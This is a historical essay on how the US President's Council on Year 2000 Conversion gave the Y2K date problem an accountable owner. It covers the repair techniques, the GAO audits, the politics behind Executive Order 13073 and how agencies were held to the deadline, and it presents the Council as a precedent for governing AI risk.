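# The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion: how a technical risk was given an owner before any disaster

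## The date problem and how it was repaired

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K problem, was the risk that computers storing the year as two digits would read 2000 as 1900 or as an invalid date, and then fail or miscalculate. It could affect benefit payments, banks, telephone networks, hospital equipment and power stations, and its deadline of midnight on 31 December 1999 could not be moved. In February 1998 the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by John Koskinen, took on the job of coordinating the response in the United States. The Council gave the risk an owner, meaning someone publicly answerable for seeing that others dealt with it, before any disaster had happened. That makes it a useful precedent for people who want public offices to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. How well the precedent applies depends partly on the defect and on the kind of work that repaired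 it.

### Why the year had two digits

Programmers of the 1950s and 1960s dropped the "19" from the year mainly to save memory. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999), in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, put the price of memory in the IBM 7094, a large computer of the early 1960s, at about $1 a byte, which is roughly one character. By 1999 a dollar bought about a million bytes. Punch cards were another reason to shorten the year. A standard card had eighty columns, each holding one character, so offices that fed cards into tabulating machines had good reason to use two columns for the year instead of four. Early programmers continued the practice, according to a 1999 essay in The New York Review of Books. The essay also mentions an economist's argument that two digits would have been the rational choice in the 1950s even with full knowledge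 of the later repair bill, because the early savings compounded.

The cost of memory does not explain why programmers kept using two-digit dates in the decades after memory became cheap. According to IBM's *The Year 2000 and 2-Digit Dates* (1996), most programmers never expected their code to be in use 20 or 30 years later. But organisations kept patching old systems instead of replacing them, and new programs had to exchange data with the old ones. A new program could store four-digit years and convert them to two digits for the exchange, but this made the software more complex and expensive, so many programmers kept to two. Programmers were still writing two-digit dates into new software well into the 1990s.

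### The arithmetic of the failure

Take a pension program that finds a person's age by subtracting the two-digit year of birth from the two-digit current year. For someone born in 1935 (leaving birthdays within the year aside) it gives:

| Year of the run | Subtraction | Result | True age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 99 − 35 | 64 | 64 |
| 2000 | 00 − 35 | −35 | 65 |

If the pension starts at 65, the program rejects this person in the year they qualify. An age of −35 is easy to notice, but IBM described a worse case, in which a program that can't handle negative numbers drops the minus sign. The program then gives the pensioner's age as 35, which no clerk would question, and if it saves that age to a database, every other program that uses the record picks up the error.

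The same defect had other forms. Programs that sorted records by date would put 2000 ahead of 1999. Some programmers had used 99 or 12/31/99 as a code for "no expiration date", so a real date could now trigger it. Others had missed that 2000, unlike 1900, would have a 29 February, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

Some failures occurred before 2000. IBM traced the first to about 1970, when banks' programs mishandled the final years of 30-year mortgages. In 1996 Visa told its member banks not to issue cards expiring after December 1999, because it was unsure how its computers would handle them.

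### Expanding the field or moving the window

An organisation could replace a faulty system, retire it or repair it. Fisher (1998), in *A Comparison of Year 2000 Solutions*, identified three basic repair techniques: expansion, windowing and encoding.

Expansion stores all four digits of the year. For example, 31 October 1998 changes from 981031 to 19981031 (ESJ's *Debunking Encapsulation*, 1998). This is the lasting repair, but it is laborious because the width of a field is part of a database's basic structure. *Date Compression and Year 2000 Challenges*, a 1998 programmers' article, explains that when programmers widen a field, they must also check every variable that uses the date, then every variable that uses those, and so on.

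Windowing leaves the stored two-digit years unchanged and adds a rule for interpreting them. The programmer picks a pivot, say 50, and the program then treats 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049 and 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999.

In the pension example, a pivot of 50 would place a 1935 birth in 2035. A pivot of 20 gives the right age, 65, because 35 becomes 1935 and 00 becomes 2000. But that window ends in 2019, after which the program will read 2020 as 1920. Every window spans 100 years, so extending it back a year to cover older birth dates also makes it end a year sooner. A sliding window, which moves the pivot along with the current date, avoids the fixed deadline, but it loses its oldest year of dates every year.

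Encoding, the third technique, keeps the two-digit year but changes what the digits represent. One version moved every stored date back 28 years, the period after which weekdays and leap years repeat, so that 31 October 1998 became 701031. Dates on both sides of 2000 then sorted correctly, provided that every program using the file added the 28 years back.

Expansion was the better engineering, but by 1999 many organisations no longer had time for it. ESJ's *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999) described windowing as the practical way to finish. Dorobek's *Windowing could make Y2K linger* (1999) found federal officials and contractors divided over whether windowing would cause problems later. Some officials expected to replace the windowed systems before the windows ran out. Don Arnold of the contractor Wang Federal Systems replied that people had once dismissed the Year 2000 problem on the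 same grounds. The Agriculture Department kept a database of which systems had a windowed repair and when each window ended.

Two repaired systems could also disagree if they used different pivots. An unverified list in the mailing-list post *Windowing* (2000) gives one commercial product a window of 1980 to 2079 and another 1969 to 2068. The first would read the year "70" as 2070, and the second would read it as 1970. In an interview with Dorobek, Kathleen Adams, a former Social Security systems official, acknowledged this danger in data exchanges but did not think it would be "a big deal".

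### Five phases, and where the effort went

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, set out a standard plan for the work in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997). It had five phases:

1. Awareness: managers learn what the problem could do to their agency, appoint someone to run the programme and give that person an office.
2. Assessment: staff list every system, work out which tasks depend on it, and decide what to repair first.
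3. Renovation: programmers convert, replace or retire the systems.
4. Validation: testers check the repaired systems, singly and together.
5. Implementation: the agency returns them to daily service, in some cases running old and new versions side by side for a while.

In the second phase, agencies ranked their systems mainly by whether they were mission-critical, meaning that their failure would stop an agency from carrying out an essential task. GAO assumed that agencies might lack the time, money or skill to repair everything. They had to deal with mission-critical systems and should deal with other important ones, while systems supporting marginal functions could wait. Each agency decided which of its systems were mission-critical.

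Much of the work came before and after renovation. Programmers had to find a date before they could change it. Many federal systems were 20 to 25 years old, with poor documentation and sometimes millions of lines of code in obsolete languages. For some, the source code, the version of a program that people can edit, might be missing. The Senate committee counted over 500 programming languages in use and cited an estimate of 36 million programs, so no single tool could search them all. Programmers had also named their date fields however they liked. IBM suggested searching for strings such as DOB, DTE, AS-OF and THISDATE, then following each match through the code to see where the data came from and where it went next.

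Testing was even more expensive. GAO expected it to take over a year and use more than half of a programme's resources. Repairs introduce new mistakes, and components that work separately may fail when combined. Testers also had to set the clock forward past 1 January 2000, which they could not safely do on a computer processing that month's benefits, so IBM recommended an isolated duplicate system.

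GAO estimated that formal testing catches only 80 to 90 per cent of software errors and that the rest appear in use. It therefore wanted agencies to finish renovation by mid-1998 and the last round of tests by autumn 1999. An agency that accepted this schedule had to complete its repairs about eighteen months before the public deadline.

### Embedded chips

Embedded chips were harder to inspect and repair than ordinary software. An embedded chip is a processor built into a piece of equipment, such as a pump, a lift or a medical device, and its program is often fixed inside it. Engineers who suspected a date fault in a chip could seldom correct the code, so they usually had to find the affected part and replace it.

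It was also hard to tell which chips mattered. The New York Review of Books essay noted that most car electronics count hours or miles of running and have no calendar, so the new year would not affect them. Other devices kept an internal calendar for no purpose their users could see. Owners had to ask the manufacturer, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advised governments in *The Year 2000* (1998) to plan for the possibility that the manufacturer's assurance was wrong. The OECD estimated that up to 25 billion chips were installed, while the essay, a year later, gave a figure of 50 billion. With totals that uncertain, the prediction that only 1 to 3 per cent would fail offered limited reassurance.

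Date faults could affect physical equipment as well as records such as bills. The Senate committee reported that people had already found faults needing repair in medical treatment devices, water and electricity controls and airport runway lighting. The essay in The New York Review of Books describes a drill in which Chrysler set the computer clocks at one of its plants to 2000. The production machinery mostly kept working, but the security system broke down and staff could not open the doors for hours. This is decent evidence that a date fault could disable equipment nobody thought of as a computer. It doesn't establish how common such faults were, and Fisher and Cherry complained in *Embedded Systems and the Year 2000 Problem* about how much conflicting information was circulating in the first half of 1999.

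### Linked systems

An organisation could repair all its own systems and still have problems exchanging data with others. Suppose an agency expands its years to four digits and sends 19981031 to a partner whose program reads the first six characters as a two-digit year, month and day. The program would read the date as year 19, month 98, day 10. The usual remedy was a bridge, a small program that converted dates from one format to the other, together with a filter that blocked bad incoming dates. Both required the two organisations to talk to each other first.

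A GAO review, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998), found that by the summer of 1998 federal and state coordinating bodies had agreed on a four-digit year for data exchanges, but only two of 39 state-level organisations had finished assessing their exchanges. *GAO: Beware data exchanges* (Route Fifty, 1998) summarised the findings, reporting that flawed data from outside seemed a bigger threat to government systems than the government's own bad code.

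By mid-February 2000, for example, contractors for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, had received at least 50,475 claims from 872 submitters for treatment dated 1900 or 2099, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). Officials traced most of the claims to health care providers that had not upgraded their own systems. The contractors sent the claims back instead of processing them, which delayed the providers' payments.

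Besides data, every organisation relied on electricity, telephones and transport, which hardly any controlled. John Pasqua of AT&T, itself a telephone supplier, asked what the point was of getting it right if others did not. "We are only one link in the chain," he said.

### Contingency plans and fix on failure

Because of this dependence, GAO wanted every agency to have contingency plans, however well its repairs were going. A contingency plan sets out how to keep a service running if its computers fail, for instance by issuing payments by hand or hiring a contractor. In a second guide titled *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998), GAO asked agencies to decide in advance the minimum level of service they would accept, the event that would trigger the plan, and the team that would restore normal operations. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999), several agencies had intended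 early in 1998 to write such plans only if their repairs fell behind schedule.

Fix on failure is the policy of leaving a system alone and repairing it only if it breaks. It can be sensible when a fault would be obvious, harmless and quick to fix. Jeanne Sheldon, who tested Microsoft's Office software for the date change, described a factory line that stops because its elapsed time has turned negative; operators could restart it by switching the controlling computers off and on. The policy works much less well for silent errors, because wrong records pile up before anyone notices. It also depends on help being available when many others may need it in the same week. The Senate committee put the cost of recovering from failures of mission-critical business systems at $20,000 to $3.5 million, and the average time to restore lost functions at 3 to 15 days.

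Many organisations ended up with this policy. The committee cited a survey in which more than 40 per cent of 14 million small businesses planned to take no action. The figure includes both owners who had weighed the risk and those who had never thought about it.

### Known defect, uncertain damage

Anyone could reproduce the defect with a subtraction, and everyone knew the deadline. The repair was also familiar, and IBM and GAO both judged it technically undemanding. It was difficult because of the number of systems and the links between them. Nobody could forecast the damage. Ten months before the deadline, after ten hearings, the Senate committee wrote that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January 2000 because "the data simply does not exist."

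Each agency, state, hospital, utility and supplier was responsible for its own computers and had little say over anyone else's. GAO could recommend that an agency give one programme manager authority over its whole repair effort, but before February 1998 no federal official had the job of monitoring all these organisations together.

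## How the problem got an owner before any disaster

Before 1998, the date problem belonged mostly to computer staff, who rarely had the authority to make their organisations repair it. The Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions, began work in 1989. The Federal Highway Administration learned of the defect in the late 1980s and started its own repairs. The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *The Year 2000 Problem* (1998) reports that no one else in the Department of Transportation followed, even though the department also ran air traffic control. In February 1997, the department's acting chief information officer told Congress that he had first heard of the problem the previous August.

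Managers had reasons to put the work off. Repairing a system added no new functions and took money from other projects, and many managers believed that someone would invent an automatic fix. Koskinen recalled in Dorobek's *The lesson of Y2K* (2000) that in many organisations the Year 2000 problem was "just another problem battling for scarce resources."

### A committee, a hearing and an appeal to the President

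The first attempt at coordination was an interagency committee led by Social Security. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, formed it in late 1995. Nunno (1999), in *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*, credits the committee with the five-phase plan that GAO and the agencies adopted, and with a rule that agencies buy only products able to handle the new dates. In December 1996 OMB attached it to the new Chief Information Officers Council, made up of the agencies' heads of computing. The committee could share methods but had no power to make agencies use them. Its chair, Kathleen Adams of Social Security, told Congress in July 1997 that each agency's chief information officer and OMB were responsible for success or failure.

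Members of Congress wanted someone more senior. In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, asked the Congressional Research Service to study the problem's likely effects. He also urged President Clinton to appoint an aide to direct the federal work, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate special committee's final report. The first bill on the subject followed that September and proposed a commission to study the problem and advise the President. In July 1997 Moynihan was still seeking support for such a commission, *Washington Technology* (1997) reported.

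In the House, Stephen Horn, a California Republican who chaired a subcommittee on government management, held the first congressional hearing on the problem on 16 April 1996. Two weeks later he and the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Carolyn Maloney, sent thirteen questions to the heads of 24 departments and agencies. Only nine had a plan, seventeen had no estimate of the cost, and five had not made any official responsible for the problem. Horn began publishing grades for each agency that summer, and Congress ordered OMB to produce a strategy, a timetable and a cost estimate.

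In February 1997 GAO added the date problem to its high-risk list, which it had started in 1990 to identify federal programmes especially vulnerable to waste, fraud, abuse and mismanagement. GAO's *High-Risk Series* (1997) named five new areas, bringing the total to 25. Two of the five, the date problem and the 2000 census, concerned events three years away. GAO later said it had wanted to draw attention to the government's exposure and improve agencies' planning. The listing gave Congress a reason to question officials, though it did not let GAO order repairs. According to Nunno's *Year 2000 Problem* (1999), the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee held three hearings that spring on issues from the high-risk reports, and the date problem came up at each.

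### Why nobody held the whole problem

OMB came closest to owning the problem. Sally Katzen, who ran its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, spoke for the administration at hearings and coordinated its progress reports to Congress. But she had many other duties. In 2000, GAO reported that her former office was reviewing about 500 regulations a year and acting on 3,000 to 5,000 requests from agencies to collect information. The administration had also confined its efforts to federal computers, so banks, hospitals and power companies were outside Katzen's job.

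Katzen did not think the government needed a single coordinator. She told Horn's subcommittee that no "dose of medicine administered at a centralized point" would cure the problem. She was right about the repairs, since only the people who ran a system could find the dates in it. But that didn't rule out the need for someone to watch over all the systems, because agencies depended on one another. Social Security relied on the Treasury's Financial Management Service to issue its payments. In February 1998, nine years after Social Security began its repairs, that office had finished 16 per cent of its mission-critical systems.

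Financial regulators were responsible for another part of the problem. In February and April 1997, Senators Alfonse D'Amato and Robert Bennett, both Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, asked six of them what they were doing about it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, described detailed plans for repair and testing. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that some of the others showed little more than a general awareness of the problem, and that many simply referred the senators to guidelines from a joint council of banking regulators. Even a diligent banking regulator had no authority over the telephone and electricity companies that banks depended on.

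Congress had the same difficulty. Bennett chaired a subcommittee on financial services, which struggled to reach industries outside banking. The Senate did not create a special committee with a broader scope until April 1998, two months after Clinton's order.

### From a bipartisan letter to an executive order

On 10 July 1997 Horn held a joint hearing with Constance Morella, a Maryland Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on technology. OMB's figures showed that 18 of the 24 largest agencies had not finished assessing their systems by mid-May. GAO's Joel Willemssen said OMB's attitude implied there was no cause for alarm, and argued that agencies needed to move more urgently. Katzen nevertheless concluded in her prepared testimony that the problem would be "a non-event". Tom Davis, a Republican on Horn's subcommittee, asked whether she shouldn't be more cautious.

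Five days later Horn, Morella and two Democrats, Maloney and Bart Gordon, wrote to Clinton. They asked him to explain the problem to the public, order agencies to give it the highest priority and appoint a "czar", an official in charge of one problem across departments. "Everybody recognizes that you need somebody at the top," Morella said in GCN's *Hill calls for 2000 czar* (1997). Until then, the administration had said that Katzen already had the job.

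Bennett made a similar request in a November 1997 letter to Clinton about the lack of national leadership. He asked for a czar to oversee the federal repairs and start a joint effort with private companies. Horn repeated his call for a full-time coordinator in December.

On 14 January 1998 the White House announced that Katzen was leaving OMB for an economic policy post. House Republicans planned a bill to create the position that Clinton had not created. Munro and Wakeman (1998), in *White House Urged to Name Year 2000 Czar*, quoted Katzen as saying that the position was unnecessary because the right people were already in the right places. They also reported that Morella said she knew of nobody who would volunteer for it.

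Clinton and Vice President Al Gore raised the problem at a Cabinet meeting that same month, according to Clinton's *Memorandum on the Year 2000 Computer Problem* (1999). The Christian Science Monitor's *The Politics of Year 2000 Computer Glitches* describes what was probably the same meeting. Gore's technical presentation bored his colleagues until he told them that Americans would hold the White House accountable and that "one of you" would probably take the blame. Koskinen later told a House committee that Clinton had made agency heads fully responsible for their own mission-critical systems, according to Nextgov's *White House assures Congress it is on top of Y2K* (1998).

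Clinton signed Executive Order 13073, which created the Council, on 4 February 1998. The White House faxed a copy to a hearing that Horn and Morella were holding that day on whether the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could get air traffic control ready in time. The director of OMB had tracked down Koskinen in Amsterdam. Koskinen had left OMB the previous July after three years as its deputy director for management. In GovExec's *The Year 2000 Czar* (1998), he said it was hard to say no once Gore and Clinton had spoken to him. He planned to spend about half his time on organisations outside the federal government. Katzen, who had argued against the post three weeks earlier, became the Council's vice chair.

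### What took the place of a disaster

A disaster usually convinces people that a danger is real and forces someone to answer for it. Here something else had to do both.

The fixed date probably explains only part of why the Year 2000 problem got an owner before any disaster. OMB argued in 2000 that a finite problem with a fixed deadline was much simpler to manage than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. But people had always known when 2000 would arrive, and a distant deadline makes it easy to delay. Early in 1997, 12 of the 14 federal departments planned to put their repairs into service in the last three months of 1999.

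The date became more useful when people measured progress against it. In December 1997 Horn's staff and GAO projected when each agency would finish at its current pace. The Departments of Energy and Labor would finish in 2019, Defense in 2012 and Transportation in 2010. At the FAA hearing a consultant, Stanley Graham, calculated that the agency would miss the deadline by more than seven months if its schedule stopped slipping, and by almost nine and a half years if it kept slipping at the same rate. These forecasts were crude because they assumed that nobody would speed up. But they let people point to a named agency that was already behind, rather than to a breakdown that might happen in two years.

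It also helped that anyone could demonstrate the defect by setting a clock forward. When staff at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, tried this in 1993, the whole system went dark. In a similar test by Phillips Petroleum on a North Sea oil rig, the safety system for detecting hydrogen sulphide, a deadly gas, stopped working. These results were harder to dismiss than the evidence for most future risks, which sceptics can call a model or a guess. But the tests did not show how much damage to expect, or make anyone responsible for preventing it. NORAD's test came more than four years before Clinton's order, and at the end of 1997 the Defense Department was among the agencies furthest behind.

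Within the federal government, auditors have a good claim to credit. GAO put the problem on its high-risk list, gave agencies a method and publicly contradicted OMB's reassurances. The evidence on private auditors and insurers is thinner. In *Comparing Y2K and Climate Change*, Harihareswara (2019) looked for research on why institutions had acted and concluded that insurers, auditors and industry groups were "really crucial". Auditors disclosed a lot about companies' readiness, and insurers often required the auditors' work. But by her own account she spent only a few hours on the question. Her conclusion is also about companies, and no insurer appears in the accounts of how Clinton came to appoint Koskinen.

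Lawyers were making companies nervous. The attorney Vito Peraino told a House hearing in March 1997 that the problem was "a litigation catastrophe waiting to happen", and cited an estimate of $300 billion to $600 billion for repairs worldwide. Fear of being sued gave companies a reason to repair their systems, but it also made the problem harder to coordinate by discouraging them from talking about those systems. One consultant told the House committee that many suppliers were refusing to answer questions about their readiness or, on legal advice, answering only vaguely.

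Disclosure rules did less than their supporters had hoped. On 10 November 1997 Bennett introduced a bill to make listed companies tell investors more about their preparations, and the SEC responded by doing more to raise awareness. But when companies reported in March 1998, the Senate committee found the amount of information "disappointingly low". Some had left the problem out as immaterial to their business. Committee staff heard privately that many companies would rather pay an SEC fine than see their share price fall. These reports came after Clinton's order, so they can't have prompted it. At most, Bennett's difficulty in reaching companies outside finance strengthened his case for a national coordinator.

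There is little sign of mass alarm before February 1998, though many programmers remember public panic as what finally made their bosses act. In July 1997 Harris Miller, who led a trade association of technology companies, warned members of Congress that their phones would "ring off the hook" once constituents noticed the problem, which suggests that few were calling yet. In October 1998 Horn's colleagues were still complaining that Clinton had not explained the problem to the public. Harihareswara looked into the research after seeing a claim on an internet forum that public panic had made bosses act. She found that press coverage did influence regulators and executives, but thought the full story was "a lot more complicated". The press did matter in a smaller way, by informing politicians. In *On All Shores*, Moynihan (1997) told the Senate about a Financial Times article reporting that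 English financial experts thought it was already too late for a complete solution.

Rivalry between Congress and the White House best fits the timing of the order. In the three weeks before it, the administration's main spokesperson on the subject changed jobs, House Republicans threatened to create the post by law, and Horn and Morella prepared to question the FAA in public. Gore also had a personal stake, because he was associated with technology and expected to run for president in 2000. A Democratic Senate aide told Munro and Wakeman that Gore was "squarely in the gun sights".

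But politics also gave the White House a reason to do nothing. Scattered responsibility would also spread the blame, and a Republican aide thought the administration could avoid blame only by staying away from the problem. Morella argued that getting involved was risky for Gore but doing nothing was riskier. By January Gore was making much the same argument to the Cabinet. Moynihan, Maloney and Gordon were Democrats asking a Democratic president to act, so partisanship alone doesn't explain the pressure.

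The timing does not prove why Clinton changed course, but the best explanation is that auditors and congressional staff used the fixed date to show that agencies were already failing, and politicians then made it likely that the White House would be blamed. The demonstrations made the danger hard to deny. Lawsuits, disclosure rules and the press probably affected companies more than they affected the decision to appoint Koskinen.

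### Early failures and the cost of starting late

No disaster had occurred when the Council was created, but the date problem had already caused some harm. In 1995 computers at the Unum Life Insurance Company deleted 700 records of brokers' licences because they read an expiry year of "00" as 1900. A Defense Department supply agency issued a notice that a three-year contract signed in 1997 was 97 years overdue. Shops turned away customers whose credit cards expired in 2000. More than 40 per cent of the American companies in one survey had already had a related failure. Each organisation could correct its own error, which may be why hundreds of small failures had less effect than one large failure would have had.

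GAO judged that the government was "slow initially", and the dates support this. Nearly 22 months passed between Horn's first hearing and Clinton's order, which left just under 23 months before the deadline. Koskinen started on 9 March 1998. OMB's target for agencies to finish renovating their systems had been brought forward from December to September 1998, so he had less than seven months. At the Treasury, which collects taxes and issues most federal payments, staff had renovated 22 per cent of mission-critical systems.

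The cost of the delay is hard to determine. OMB's estimate of the federal repair bill rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to almost $4 billion in January 1998, and the final figure was about $8.5 billion. Much of that increase probably reflects poor early estimates, which Bruce Hall of the research firm Gartner compared to pricing a house renovation without knowing how many rooms the house had.

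Other problems are easier to trace to the shortage of time. By the autumn of 1998, more and more contractors were refusing new work because they were fully booked until January 2000. Agencies took staff and money from other projects, and GAO warned that they might neglect computer security while hurrying to repair dates. In May 1998 the head of the Internal Revenue Service, which collects federal taxes, asked Congress to postpone reforms it wanted at the agency. He said that otherwise getting the computers ready by 2000 would be "virtually impossible".

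The late start also lowered the government's ambitions. In March 1998 Horn said that many federal systems would not be ready and the aim now was to protect the most important ones. Koskinen had already told GovExec on the day of his appointment that agencies would have to choose which repairs could wait. He said there was "a statistical probability that not all agencies' systems will be effectively fixed."

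## The chair's powers and how federal agencies were held to the deadline

Clinton's order gave Koskinen a high rank and broad responsibilities but very little enforcement power. The agencies that owned the government's mission-critical systems did not report to him, and fewer than half of those systems were ready for 2000 when he took the post.

### What the order gave the chair

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, issued without a vote in Congress. In *Executive Order 13073*, Clinton (1998) told agencies to make sure the date problem disrupted no critical federal programme. They also had to help state, local and tribal governments whose computers were tied to federal ones, cooperate with private operators of critical systems such as banks and power companies, and raise the problem with their foreign counterparts.

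The Council was to have one representative from each executive department and from any other agency the chair wanted. Its chair had to be an Assistant to the President, the top rank of White House staff. Katzen had handled the problem from an office inside OMB, whereas Koskinen could approach Cabinet secretaries as one of the President's senior aides. He had four duties:

- to oversee agencies' work on their own systems
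- to speak for the executive branch on the subject, at home and abroad
- to coordinate federal policy with state, local and tribal governments
- to promote "appropriate Federal roles" in what private companies were doing.

Koskinen was to "oversee" agencies, but he could only "promote" a federal role with companies. The wording reflects how much authority the White House had over each group.

The chair and the director of OMB had to report jointly to President Clinton at least once a quarter on the agencies' progress. This tied the chair to the office that reviewed every agency's budget, and an agency head who fell behind could expect Clinton to hear about it.

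Koskinen could decide what resources he needed from agencies, and their heads had to give him information and support and lend him staff if he asked. Both powers applied only as far as existing law allowed, so he could not take money that Congress had set aside for something else. Agency heads had to give the date problem their highest priority and send someone to the Council with enough authority and experience to commit the agency's resources. Ten existing bodies, including the Chief Information Officers Council and the National Security Council, had to help the chair on request.

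### What the order left out

The order gave Koskinen no power to write regulations and no budget for repairs. Agencies had to pay for the work themselves or ask OMB and Congress for more money. The order set no penalty for agency heads who ignored it, and only Clinton could dismiss a Cabinet secretary. Its last section ruled out lawsuits by stating that the order created no rights anyone could enforce.

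Koskinen had no authority over companies or state governments. His authority over independent regulators, such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC, was less clear, because Congress keeps them at some distance from the president. The order's definition of an agency included them, since it excluded only the courts and Congress, but Koskinen requested their membership rather than requiring it.

Edward Yardeni, an economist at the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, thought the arrangement was inadequate. He had become one of the best-known pessimists about the date problem. In *Year 2000 Recession?*, Yardeni (1998) complained under the heading "Clinton's New Council Too Weak" that Koskinen was no czar, would have few staff and would not start until 9 March. Koskinen had described himself as a "coordinator, facilitator, and catalyst" who would not take over the agencies' work. Yardeni wanted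 a central "war-room" and a second council to plan for failures in power, telephones, banking and other essential systems.

He also objected to the whole method of repair, because an agency's managers could change which systems they classed as mission-critical. He warned that, under pressure to show progress, they might relabel a late system as non-critical. An agency might also give up on a system it thought unimportant but another organisation depended on. In March 1998, after reading OMB's latest progress report, he raised his estimate of the chance of a severe global recession from 40 to 60 per cent, though he admitted there was "nothing scientific" about the number.

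Yardeni accurately described the chair's lack of formal power, but he was wrong to write that the order limited the Council to overseeing the executive branch. The order also covered states, companies and foreign governments.

### Visits, invitations and monthly meetings

Koskinen made up for some of this by visiting every Cabinet secretary and agency head, as he recalled in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*. He told them they could send anyone to the Council who knew the agency's work broadly and could make decisions on the spot. By July 1998 he had met the heads of 43 agencies, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998).

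Koskinen also invited the independent regulators. They usually prefer to stay clear of White House initiatives, but by his account all of them agreed to join, including the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Federal Communications Commission. These agencies had legal powers over banks, stock markets and telephone companies that he lacked, and he now had regular contact with the people who could use them. The Federal Reserve later led the Council's work with the financial industry.

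Koskinen told governors, mayors and company presidents that they only had to ask "how are we doing on Y2K?" at every senior staff meeting, and did not need to understand the problem themselves. The people responsible would then want to have progress to report. Some leaders asked him to attend, and he ended up at monthly meetings with the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Transportation, the head of the FAA and the mayor of Washington.

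That is how he remembered it more than twenty years later, but he gave a different reason at the time. In July 1998 he told reporters that he would attend the monthly senior management meetings of the six agencies that OMB had just rated as making the least progress: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Education, Transportation, and Health and Human Services, and the Agency for International Development. Both accounts may be true, but the 1998 one suggests that poor progress was enough reason for the chair to attend an agency's meetings, whether or not its head had invited him.

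He said he had no "great new insights" to offer these agencies. He mainly pressed them to put the date problem ahead of their other computer work. The Health Care Financing Administration, which ran Medicare, postponed changes required by a recent budget law because they needed the same programmers. The FAA put off upgrades, and Congress let the Internal Revenue Service delay some of its reforms. In May 1999 OMB told all agencies to avoid new regulations and computer changes that could undo finished repairs, according to its *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999).

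In January 1998 the FAA had no central management for its Year 2000 work, no complete list of its critical systems and no schedule. By September 1999 GAO judged that the agency had made excellent progress, and credited a strong programme office that the FAA had set up on GAO's advice. Koskinen attended the agency's leadership meetings over much of the same period, and Horn questioned its head in public, so the contributions of the office, Koskinen and Horn can't be separated.

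### Reports, grades and audits

Koskinen knew which agencies to visit from their quarterly reports to OMB. OMB had started collecting these before the Council existed, after its director promised Congress in March 1997 to report every quarter. In mid-February, May, August and November, each agency sent OMB counts of its mission-critical systems, those already able to handle the new dates, and those that had passed through each phase of repair. OMB analysed the figures and published a report about a month later.

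It also sorted the agencies into three tiers. Tier three was for agencies making satisfactory progress, such as Social Security, and held about a third of them in the summer of 1998. Tier two, which included the Treasury, was for agencies that were making progress but still had serious difficulties. Tier one contained the six agencies whose meetings Koskinen attended. He pointed out that they had some of the government's oldest and most complicated systems, so a low tier did not necessarily mean poor management.

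Horn's subcommittee then used the same reports, along with follow-up work by its own staff and GAO, to give agencies letter grades. The standard rose over time. In July 1996 an agency could get a good grade for having a plan and putting someone in charge, and four agencies received an A. By September 1997 Horn wanted to see repairs, and he gave only one of 24 agencies an A. In 1998 the grades depended mainly on how many mission-critical systems an agency had repaired, and partly on its contingency plans, data exchanges and embedded chips. The government as a whole received a D-minus in March, an F in June and a D in September.

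The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight noted that the subcommittee's Democratic staff took no part in preparing the report cards. The grades were therefore the Republican majority's judgement of a Democratic administration, though they were based on the administration's own figures. Some evidence suggests that the grades worked. The Department of Energy later reported that they had caught the attention of its senior managers and motivated them. The department had received an F in both June and September 1998, so it had little reason to praise Horn's grading.

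GAO and the inspectors general, auditors based inside each agency, checked the agencies' claims. In a June 1998 audit, the Defense Department's inspector general estimated that staff had properly validated only 109 of 430 systems that the department had reported as compliant the previous November. The Agriculture Department had listed 15 replacement systems as compliant while they were still being planned. GAO also added up the agencies' August 1998 cost estimates and got $6.3 billion, while OMB had reported $5.4 billion from the same documents.

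The last step was to press the agencies that had fallen behind. At a hearing in March 1998, Horn urged Koskinen to make them report every week, because some had done "absolutely nothing" in the previous quarter. OMB chose monthly reports, starting that summer. In June 1999, when most agencies had finished, it dropped the tiers and required the remaining ten to account each month for every unfinished mission-critical system. Listing systems by name made delays harder to hide than reporting a percentage did. The Agriculture Department, for example, had to give completion dates for a system that tracked cotton stocks and a database on animal diseases.

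The Department of Education went through most of this cycle. Horn's subcommittee gave it a D in June 1998, and by July it was in OMB's lowest tier and Koskinen was attending its monthly meetings. In September its grade fell to an F, based on figures from mid-August. In May 1999 it reported that all its mission-critical systems were compliant, so the F had not meant that the department was incapable of finishing. The department faced a bad grade, Koskinen's attendance and an approaching deadline at the same time, so its recovery doesn't show which mattered most.

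### What the compliance figures measured

The official figures for the 24 largest agencies rose as follows:

| Date | Mission-critical systems reported as compliant |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| August 1998 | 50% |
| February 1999 | 79% |
| May 1999 | 93% |
| November 1999 | 99% |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

*Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (Dorobek, 1999) gives the November figure. *The Federal Government Is Y2K Ready* (White House, 1999) reports that only eight systems remained by 14 December, most of them for internal office administration.

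Agencies sped up sharply in the autumn of 1998. The House committee had calculated that only 66 per cent of systems would be compliant by March 1999 if agencies continued at that summer's pace. They passed that level by February, but still missed the government's deadline of 31 March 1999, which would have left nine months for further testing. In mid-May they still had 410 systems to finish, 264 of them in the Defense Department.

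The percentages could overstate how much had been repaired, because agencies reported on themselves and did not all mean the same thing by "compliant". Keith Rhodes of GAO said the assurances managers heard from suppliers ranged from a long document written by the company's lawyers to one that amounted to "we don't foresee a problem; and if you have one, call us." A manager who accepted such an assurance could count the system as ready without testing it.

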